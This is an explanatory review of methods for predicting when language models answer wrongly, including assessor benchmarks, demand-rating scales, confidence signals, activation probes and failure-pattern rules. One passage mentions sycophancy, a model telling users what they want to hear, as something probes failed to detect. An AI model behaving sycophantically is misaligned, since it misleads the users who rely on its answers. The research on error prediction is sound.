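|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ | 0.81 | 70% | 40% |
| B | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ | 0.81 | 80% | 30% |

Pairing each of the seven correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Assessor A ranks four correct answers above the highest-ranked error, six above the next and seven above the last, so it orders 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, or about 0.81. Assessor B also orders 3 + 7 + 7 = 17 pairs correctly.

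AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If assessor A halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same, though the probabilities would be badly off. Other measures, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the mark), would change.

A user deciding which outputs to keep needs a more specific measure, such as an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the model is on the outputs that remain after the user rejects those with the lowest scores. With assessor A, accuracy is 70% if the user rejects nothing, 78% after one rejection, 75% after two and 86% after three. Accuracy falls at the second rejection because the rejected answer was correct. It reaches 100% after six rejections.

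Pacchiardi and colleagues use this curve to find the "predictably valid region", the largest acceptance rate at which the error rate among accepted outputs stays within a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, the user can keep seven answers with assessor A, one of them wrong, and eight with assessor B. At 10%, A is better because B gives a high score to one wrong answer. So the ranking of two assessors with the same AUROC can depend on the tolerance.

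How large the region can get depends on the model's accuracy. If a model is right on a share a of inputs and the tolerance is t, a perfect assessor keeps all the correct outputs and as many errors as the tolerance allows, which comes to

a / (1 − t)

of all outputs, or everything if this exceeds 1. A model with 75% accuracy could thus have a valid region of 94% at a 20% tolerance and 79% at a 5% tolerance. An assessor that scores at random leaves accuracy at about 75% however many outputs the user rejects, so the region is close to zero at both tolerances.

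PredictaBoard ranks pairs of a model and an assessor, because an assessor's success depends partly on the model it assesses. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, since an assessor that always outputs 0 is never wrong about it. The valid region corrects for this, because such a model has no correct outputs to keep. A developer can improve a pair by building a better assessor or by making the model's errors more regular, even if the model becomes somewhat less accurate. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a driving system that always detects pedestrians by day and often misses them at night. It may be safer than a system that misses fewer pedestrians overall but at random, because the driver knows when to take over.

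### Predicting errors from the text of a question

For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the answers of 41 language models to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They represented the text of each question as numbers in four ways. The simplest used short sequences of items in the text, and the most powerful used embeddings from OpenAI, which give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They used three classifiers with each representation, which gave 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 pairs of a model and an assessor.

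Most of the assessors did about as well as guessing. The best had an AUROC near 0.7, so they ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 70% of the time. For the best pairs of model and assessor, the valid region was fairly large at a 20% error tolerance but fell sharply at 10% and 5%. At tolerances stricter than 5%, it was close to zero for every assessor.

Arithmetic helps explain the fall. The most accurate model in the collection, OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o, got about 75% of the questions right. Suppose an assessor rejects a group of questions on which this model is wrong half the time. If the group makes up a sixth of all questions, rejecting it removes a third of the model's errors and brings the error rate on the rest down to 20%. A weak assessor can find a group that size, but to bring the error rate down to 5% it would need one that makes up 44% of all questions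 and contains 89% of the errors, which it can't find.

Assessors did worst on the least accurate models. For these models, no assessor beat a constant prediction equal to the model's average accuracy, and more powerful embeddings made the predictions worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assessors had fitted noise. The reason may be that weak models got many multiple-choice questions right by chance, which no assessor could predict from the text. For the accurate models, more powerful embeddings improved the predictions, so the text did carry some information about those models' errors.

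Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the ten worst misses from one of the best assessor-model pairs, in which the model was GPT-4o. When the assessor predicted success with high confidence and GPT-4o failed, the questions were short and often looked straightforward. When it predicted failure and GPT-4o succeeded, the questions were very long, and many were about law or engineering. The researchers attributed the misses to GPT-4o because they considered the assessor's estimates reasonable. But the same examples would also fit an assessor that relies largely on length and subject, which are useful cues on one set of exam questions but may be useless on another.

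In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues took assessors trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them, without further training, on BIG-Bench Hard, an unfamiliar set of 5,761 questions from difficult tasks. They did this for the 38 models with results on both benchmarks. The valid regions were smaller than on MMLU-Pro, and different model-assessor pairs performed best. The predicted probabilities worsened even more than the ranking did.

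All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. The assessors were also meant as simple baselines for others to beat. The results show that these assessors could predict little about those models' errors from the text of an exam question, but they don't show how well a better assessor could do.

### Rating what a question demands

Another approach is to describe a question by what it takes to answer it. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; preprint 2025) does this with 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and picking out relevant information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover further sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth rating, from 0 to 100, records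 how hard the answer is to guess.

The scales run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so level 2 means one in ten and level 4 means one in a thousand. Zhou and colleagues did not measure these proportions. In a psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

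GPT-4o rated the battery's 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using a written description and three example questions for each level. Five of the researchers rated samples of 50 questions per scale by hand and resolved their larger differences through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on a scale using only the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale. They calculate the share the model answers correctly at each level and fit a falling curve to these shares. The ability is essentially the level at which the curve passes 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, about 3,800 questions qualified for the natural-science knowledge scale. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability came out at 4.3. Repeating the level-5 questions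 many times would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

Abilities and demands are on the same scale, so a user can compare them directly. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It was 90.5% accurate on GSM8K, where a typical question demands no more than level 2 on these scales. It was 13.3% accurate on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems with demands of 4 to 5.

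In the supplement to the study, Zhou and colleagues turn this comparison into a formula. If a model has ability aᵢ on scale i and the question demands dᵢ, the chance of meeting that demand is

σ(aᵢ − dᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢ − dᵢ)).

An ability of 4.5 gives 0.92 against a demand of 2 and 0.38 against a demand of 5. The formula then combines the 18 values, together with a value g for how easy the answer is to guess:

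S = [ (Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r) / 19 ]^(1/r).

With r = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lowering r gives more weight to the smallest values, which makes sense because one unmet demand can be enough to cause failure. The best AUROC, 0.76 on average, came with r = 0.25. The method doesn't train an assessor, but the abilities apparently come from the same questions as the test, so this is weaker evidence than a result on new cases.

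Their main assessor is a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. It learns directly from the 19 ratings and the marks of one model at a time, without ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two assessors that use the text of the question: a random forest given the average of the words' embeddings, and an 8-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on this task. They tested all three on 15 models in three ways: with test questions from the same tasks as the training questions, with whole tasks kept out of the training data, and with whole benchmarks kept out.

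The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. The last row is for another random forest that used only three ratings: how unusual the question is, how much work it involves and how hard the answer is to guess.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
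|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Further-trained language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Three ratings | 0.74 (0.01) | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.09) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better at ranking than the language model, though their probabilities are more accurate. They outperform the language model on unfamiliar material, and their advantage grows with distance from the training data. The three ratings in the last row reach an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks without any information about the subject or the reasoning. On new benchmarks, six well-chosen ratings do almost as well as all 19, with an AUROC of 0.74.

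Training the forest takes about four seconds per model, compared with around 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. But before the forest can make a prediction, a language model must rate the new question on every scale, which could take more computation than answering an easy question.

### Why the familiar tests look so good

Zhou and colleagues' AUROC of 0.84 is hard to compare with the 0.7 in PredictaBoard because all of PredictaBoard's training and test questions came from one benchmark, whereas Zhou and colleagues mixed 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. GPT-4o's accuracy on those ranged from 27.2% on a set of chemistry tasks to 98.9% on a set of date calculations.

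Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from these two sets, and an assessor gives every date question the same high score and every chemistry question the same low one. Its scores don't distinguish the chemistry questions GPT-4o gets right from those it gets wrong. But about 78% of the correct answers are to date questions, and almost 99% of the wrong ones are to chemistry questions, so the AUROC is 0.88, counting ties as half. The 19 ratings also gave 0.88 for GPT-4o over the whole battery.

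A second model can achieve a high AUROC by telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. This is useful to someone whose questions are just as mixed, but not to a chemist who asks only chemistry questions. The chemist would need to know the AUROC within chemistry.

The selection of questions may also have helped the assessors. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions and removed more than a quarter, mostly because the reference answer seemed doubtful, the wording was ambiguous or two automated judges could not agree on a grade. This makes the marks more reliable, but users also ask ambiguous questions. Only disagreements over GPT-4o's answers led to a question's removal, so GPT-4o's marks are probably cleaner than those of the other models. This may partly explain why all three main assessors predicted GPT-4o best on familiar tasks.

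### New kinds of task

Word embeddings provide the clearest example of an assessor failing on new material. They gave an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks, but an average of 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o it was 0.40. Presumably, the assessor had learned which words go with hard benchmarks, and that association was different or absent in the new ones.

The design of the test may have added to the effect. When researchers withhold a hard benchmark, the remaining training data are easier on average, so an assessor that finds no useful signal in the new questions will overestimate the first model's accuracy on them. It will underestimate accuracy when the withheld benchmark is easy. If researchers then rank questions from several withheld benchmarks together by predicted success, the hard questions can rank above the easy ones.

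Better cues would solve only part of the problem, because a model's success on one task may not reliably predict its success on another. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well language models predict facts about individual cases in a dataset. Success on one kind of fact often did not carry over to another, and the study concludes that users have to check a model separately on each prediction task. An assessor trained on marks from one task cannot detect that the model behaves differently on the next.

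Demand ratings help because they rate questions from different fields on the same scales. A chemistry question and a date question can both demand logical reasoning at level 3, so an assessor can apply what it learned from one to the other. Even with these ratings, AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks, and the average hides large differences between models.

| Model | Accuracy | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
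|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The two o1 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On familiar tasks, the assessors predicted the o1 models' errors almost as well as those of the other two models, but their accuracy fell much more for the o1 models on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found the same drop for the other reasoning models they tested.

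They offer two explanations for the general decline. First, 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, so a withheld benchmark may contain combinations absent from the assessor's training data. They expect a more varied set of questions to raise performance on new benchmarks to the level seen on familiar ones, but they have not tested this. Second, the battery has too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the familiar test included the same questions and the AUROC for o1 there was 0.85. It may still contribute, because if most of o1's errors fall in a few hard benchmarks, withholding one of them removes many of the errors the assessor could have learned from.

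Another possible reason is that the ratings describe the question but not how the model solves it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that the difficulty encoded in a model's activations differs from human judgements and changes with how the model generates its answers. Zhou and colleagues train a separate forest for each model, so each forest can learn that its model is weak in, say, spatial reasoning. But two questions with identical ratings always get the same prediction, even if the model reliably gets one right and the other wrong.

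The 15 models in the study are from early 2025 or before, and newer models add a further difficulty. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses ability profiles for 21 models and finds that the best now exceed level 5 on every scale. The battery has no questions rated above 5, so these abilities are extrapolated from questions that the models mostly get right. The post doesn't examine how well the ratings predict individual answers.

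The ceiling on the rating scales limits assessors as well as profiles. If almost all of a model's errors are on questions at the top of the scale, the ratings can't separate the ones it fails from the ones it solves, because both are rated "5+". Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales upwards, which would require harder questions, and human or machine raters that can tell a level 6 from a level 8.

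## Can a language model tell when its own answer is wrong?

Assessors that use only a question's text or ratings fail to predict many of a model's errors. Better evidence may come from the model itself, through the probability it gives its answer, its answers when asked the same question many times, its stated confidence, or, with access to its weights, its internal activations. Each yields a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct.

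### Four signals and how to compute them

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of an answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or, in logarithms,

S(y) = Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.72. Long answers score lower simply because they have more tokens, and equivalent wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability between them. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider questions with a short list of possible answers. They add up the probabilities of each answer's wordings and divide each sum by the total for the list. If the wordings of "yes" have a combined probability of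 0.06 and those of "no" 0.02, "yes" gets 0.06/0.08, or 0.75.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures a model's confidence in its free-text answers by having the model judge them. The model writes an answer, then receives the question and that answer with the options "True" and "False". The probability it gives "True" is the confidence score.

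Agreement among repeated answers is another signal. Suppose a model answers "Who was the third president of the United States?" ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | "Thomas Jefferson" (3), "Jefferson" (2), "It was Jefferson" (1) | 6 | 0.6 |
| James Monroe | "James Monroe" (2), "Monroe" (1) | 3 | 0.3 |
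| John Adams | "John Adams" (1) | 1 | 0.1 |

Entropy measures how scattered the answers are. With p for the share of each meaning, it is

H = −Σ p log p = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. Counting the six wordings separately, instead of grouping them by meaning, gives 1.70, which makes the model look much less certain than it is.

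Some answers are close in meaning without being the same. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a version of entropy based on how similar each pair of answers is. It gives the same 0.90 here if answers are either identical in meaning or unrelated. For ten answers split evenly between two meanings, it gives 0.69 if the meanings are unrelated and 0.33 if their similarity is 0.8. Both versions require several answers to every question, and neither can detect an error that the model repeats, since ten answers of "James Monroe" would have an entropy of 0.

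Asking the model how sure it is takes fewer resources and works even when the developer does not release the weights, but the reply can depend heavily on the wording of the request. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, but replied that it did not know when the same question followed "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model replied that it did not know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

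A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. They average them over the questions that the model goes on to get right (μ₊) and over those it gets wrong (μ₋). The direction from one average to the other is w = μ₊ − μ₋, and a new question with activations h gets the score

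score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough to show the calculation. If μ₊ = (4, 5) and μ₋ = (1, 1), then w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A question with activations (4, 3) scores (1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = 0.9. The score is positive because the question lies closer to the average of those the model gets right.

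### Predicting "I know" in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them, then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, their largest model (52 billion parameters) reached an AUROC of 0.86, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

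The table shows how well the predictions carried over to other tasks. The last column gives results for a model trained on the first four tasks together, so GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was new to both models.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
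| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

On new tasks, the probabilities were often far off, and mostly too low. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to almost every question, including those it could answer.

P(IK) responded to information that the training had not covered. The model estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly answer which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. The increase is appropriate, but it doesn't show that the model has any special knowledge of itself, because the article would make the question easier for anyone.

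### Do probes carry over to other subjects?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used trivia questions to train probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the probes with the models' stated confidence and with assessors that use only the question's text. On new trivia questions, the best text-based assessor did slightly better than the probe. The probe beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.22 in AUROC on questions about people's birth years, the countries of cities and Olympic medals, and did much better on simple sums such as 5 plus 2. But on GSM8K, no method predicted success well, and the probe stayed near chance however many trivia questions it was trained on.

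One possible reason is that a word problem takes several steps, and the model has not written any of them when it finishes reading the question. This can't be the whole explanation, because Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues found a similar divide in activations from the end of the finished answer (*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, 2025). They trained probes on seven datasets. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but they did not transfer well to or from biology or mathematics.

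Azizian and colleagues then trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on that dataset. Kadavath and colleagues had more success training on a mixture of datasets, which raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.62 to 0.75. But their mixture included arithmetic, and they retrained the whole model, whereas Azizian and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to fixed activations.

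Probes for the truth of ready-made statements, such as "Paris is in France", give more encouraging results. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes transferred between statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, and did so best when trained on the definitions, which cover the most varied topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain such transfer by comparing published probes with a classifier given only the words. After training on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, the word classifier was right on 49% of statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. The probes, on two Llama 2 models, were right on 97%. This is good evidence that activations contain information about truth that is not available from the wording alone.

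Statement probes failed in other tests. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes in some early layers, trained on simple facts, rated nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. Probes in the middle layers did not have this problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 transferred among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types did well on each. Azizian and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did almost as well as separate ones. The difficulty is therefore in applying a probe to a subject that was absent from its training data.

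### Does a probe detect wrong answers or hard questions?

A successful probe may detect that a particular answer is wrong, or only that the question is one most models get wrong. Either would give a good AUROC over a mixed set of questions. Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data. They looked only at trivia questions that just one of the two models got right.

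| Average P(IK) | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) figures for the questions that it alone got right, but only by about six percentage points. If P(IK) measured only the general difficulty of a question, a model's success would not raise its figure relative to the other model's.

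Another approach is to test whether an outside model can predict a model's errors as well as the model itself can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right. A stronger model may have an advantage because it knows more of the right answers, so the study repeated the comparison without showing the answers. It again found little sign that models have special knowledge of their own correctness.

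In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On about 80% of factual questions, any two of the models were either both right or both wrong. Someone who knew which questions one model got right could therefore predict whether another was right with about 80% accuracy, without any information about that second model. Over all questions, probes on a model's own activations predicted its correctness about as well as the best probes on another model's activations.

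Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on the questions where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% for every model and dataset. On mathematics they had no advantage. All the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full sets, so the advantage is a small improvement on a weak prediction. The subjects may differ because each model has memorised different facts, which can't be identified from another model's activations, while any model's activations can reflect how difficult a calculation is.

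Like any input-only assessor, these probes can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined whether activations can reveal this difference once the model has begun to reason. A looped language model passes each token through the same layers several times. The one Kirin studied has 2.6 billion parameters and uses its 48 layers four times per token.

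In an earlier version of the study, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. A later check found that 56% of the usable responses had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been checking an answer rather than predicting one. For a new test on logic puzzles, Kirin fixed the rule for spotting a stated answer, and all the thresholds, before generating the data. The probe could read only the opening of each response, cut short enough that at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. This cutoff came to 48 tokens, a few lines of text.

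The test covered 412 answers, of which 45 were wrong. The table compares the probe with other ways of predicting which ones.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.758 |
| Probabilities of the tokens | 0.515 |
| Simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences | 0.641 |
| Proof depth and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

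The probe clearly beat the token probabilities, but not every model that used the visible text. DeBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than generate it, did about as well as the probe, and the test had too few wrong answers (45) to show which was better. DeBERTa's result also depended on which answer was marked. The looped model sometimes kept generating text after answering, and the original marks were based on its last answer. When Kirin marked the first answer instead, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's stayed at 0.777.

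Question difficulty explained much of the probe's success. Kirin generated 1,164 further questions and gave the rival predictor the token probabilities plus six facts about each question, such as the number of rules and the depth of the proof. The rival predictor reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the margin of error on that gain included zero. One of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question, so the rival predictor was stronger than any that a user could build.

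To control for question difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the rest, so it may mostly detect early conclusions. A simple word-counting classifier did as well as the probe on these pairs, so the signs were visible in the text. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a related model.

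There is therefore strong evidence that probes can identify hard questions, but only modest evidence that they detect anything more. A probe's main advantage may be speed. Kirin tested a rival predictor that ran only after four complete answers and used their agreement, length and probabilities. Adding the early probe did not measurably improve its predictions.

### When the model settles on a wrong answer

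A model can be certain of its answer and wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied when a model settles on an answer, using problems such as whether a + b is greater than c + d. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote a response of several lines that ended in a verdict. At each token before the verdict, the researchers calculated

δ = S(yes) − S(no),

where S is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give that answer next. A δ of 2 means that "yes" gets about 88% of the probability and "no" the rest. The model counted as settled from the point where its eventual answer got at least this much and stayed ahead until the verdict. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the type of task.

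This calculation uses only the probabilities of what the model might write, not the actual sums, so δ can predict the verdict perfectly without providing any evidence that the verdict is true. In the comparison task, the model was right on 54 of 64 problems. It settled early on 62 of the 64, including 8 of the 10 it got wrong. Knowing that the model settled early therefore raises the estimated chance that it was right only from 84% to 87%.

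A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may still have this problem, even though its training labels come from the facts. A model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so the probe may learn to detect endorsement instead of correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by looking at cases where a model rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films. Lu then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct, and kept only the questions on which it gave a clear yes or no for both a right and a wrong answer.

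A probe that detects truth should score a right answer that the model rejects above a wrong answer that the model endorses. Lu ran eight tests, training probes on one subject and testing them on the other. In every test, the probe scored the wrong but endorsed answer higher in most comparisons (57% to 87%), even though its training had used only correctness labels.

Lu also calculated separate directions for endorsement and correctness. To find the endorsement direction, for example, Lu compared endorsed with rejected answers, separately for right and wrong answers, then averaged the two differences. On the conflicting cases in the new subject, the endorsement direction picked out endorsed answers with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction picked out right answers with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

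These cases were deliberately unusual, and Lu tested only simple probes based on differences between averages. A probe that follows endorsement can still be useful on ordinary questions, where endorsement and correctness mostly agree. But it would miss the errors the model is sure about, which users are also least likely to suspect. Successful transfer on simple facts can't rule out that a probe follows endorsement, because a capable model presumably endorses most true statements of that kind and rejects most false ones.

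### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state how likely its answer is to be wrong. They wanted the information that repeated answers provide without generating those answers each time.

They first sampled several answers to each training question and calculated the answers' entropy, s. They then converted this into a probability of error with the formula σ(As + B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They chose A and B to fit a separate set of answers already marked right or wrong. With invented values of A = 2 and B = −2, the entropy of 0.90 from the presidents example becomes a 45% probability of error.

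Finally, they gave the model a question and one of its own answers, had it reflect briefly and state an uncertainty u, and rewarded it for coming close to the target u*:

reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|).

If the target is 0.45, stating 0.60 earns 0.85, and stating any value from 0.40 to 0.50 earns the maximum of 0.95. The training changed only a small add-on to the model. A developer can switch the add-on on after the model has answered, so the answers stay the same.

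The table shows the results on new questions of the kinds used in training, and on GSM8K, which played no part in it.

| Method | Calibration error, familiar | AUROC, familiar | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reflection first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Trained on marks for correctness | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
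| Trained on converted entropy | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

Without training, the model's stated probability was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Having the model reflect first, which requires no training, accounted for nearly half of the improvement in AUROC on familiar questions. On GSM8K, training on entropy made the stated probabilities far more accurate on average but raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67.

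The target is also limited because it depends on the question, not the answer. A model that learned it perfectly would state a 45% chance of error for both "Thomas Jefferson" and "John Adams". Training instead on whether each answer was marked correct rewards the model for distinguishing the two. This training gave a slightly higher AUROC on familiar questions, but the trained model's calibration error on GSM8K was no better than the untrained model's.

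## How can regions of error be found and put into words?

A confidence score applies to one answer at a time, so someone who wants to know beforehand which cases to check needs a description they can remember, such as "this model often gets fractions wrong". A failure pattern describes a group of inputs (many papers call it a slice) on which a model errs unusually often. The description can be a list of conditions, a branch of a decision tree or a sentence. Some methods start with a cluster of similar inputs and then look for a description.

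### Measuring a failure pattern

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures. Let G be the cases that fit the pattern, W all the cases the model gets wrong, and C all those it gets right. Then

error share = |G ∩ W| / |W|,

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|.

The error share (also called coverage) is the fraction of all the model's errors that fall under the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right outputs inside the pattern. It carries the same information as the error rate, |G ∩ W| / |G|, on a different scale.

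Suppose a language model answers 1,000 mathematics questions and gets 100 wrong, so its base error rate is 10%. The rule "fractions with different denominators" covers 80 questions, and the model gets 40 of them wrong. The table compares this rule with a narrower and a wider one.

| Rule | Cases | Errors | Error share | Error rate | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions with different denominators, three or more steps | 20 | 16 | 16% | 80% | 4 |
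| Fractions with different denominators | 80 | 40 | 40% | 50% | 1 |
| Fractions | 300 | 60 | 60% | 20% | 0.25 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.11 |

Widening the rule to all 300 fraction questions raises the error share and lowers the other two figures. The error rate for all 300 is 20%, still twice the base rate, but only because of the 80 questions with different denominators. The other 220 contain 20 errors, or 9%. A user who checked all 300 answers would catch 20 more errors than one who checked only those 80, but would also check 200 more correct answers.

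The error ratio that justifies a warning depends on how harmful an error is. Stringham and colleagues point out that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong output in four, may seem too low to warn users about in general but high enough in medical diagnosis. One method in their study multiplies the error share by the error ratio, which favours narrow rules. The product is 0.64 for the 20-question rule and 0.40 for the 80-question rule, even though the 20-question rule misses 84 of the 100 errors.

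### Trees and lists of conditions

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about their features. To build one that describes a classifier's errors, a program picks the question that best separates the cases the classifier got wrong from those it got right, then repeats this within each resulting group.

The invented hospital model uses only age and errs on 300 of 1,000 patients. Its error rate is 20% for the young and 40% for the old. Dividing patients by blood pressure instead gives 25% and 33%, a smaller difference, so the tree splits on age first. It then splits each age group by blood pressure, which produces four groups in which the model is either always right or always wrong. The model is always wrong in two of them, so the error rule is "(old and high blood pressure) or (young and low blood pressure)".

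Because the program tests one question at a time, it can miss errors that depend on a combination of answers. If each of the four groups had 250 patients, either first question would split the patients into two sets with the same 50% error rate, so a program that stops when no single question helps would find no regions of error.

*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) uses decision trees to describe when a photo-captioning system fails. Online workers judged whether the captions of 1,000 photographs were satisfactory. The paper represents each photograph by the objects in it, groups similar photographs into 30 clusters, and trains a tree for each cluster to predict the workers' verdict. In the baseball cluster, the caption was usually wrong when the system's object detector reported a kite. In the kitchen cluster, captions often failed when someone in the picture was standing,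 apparently because workers preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking.

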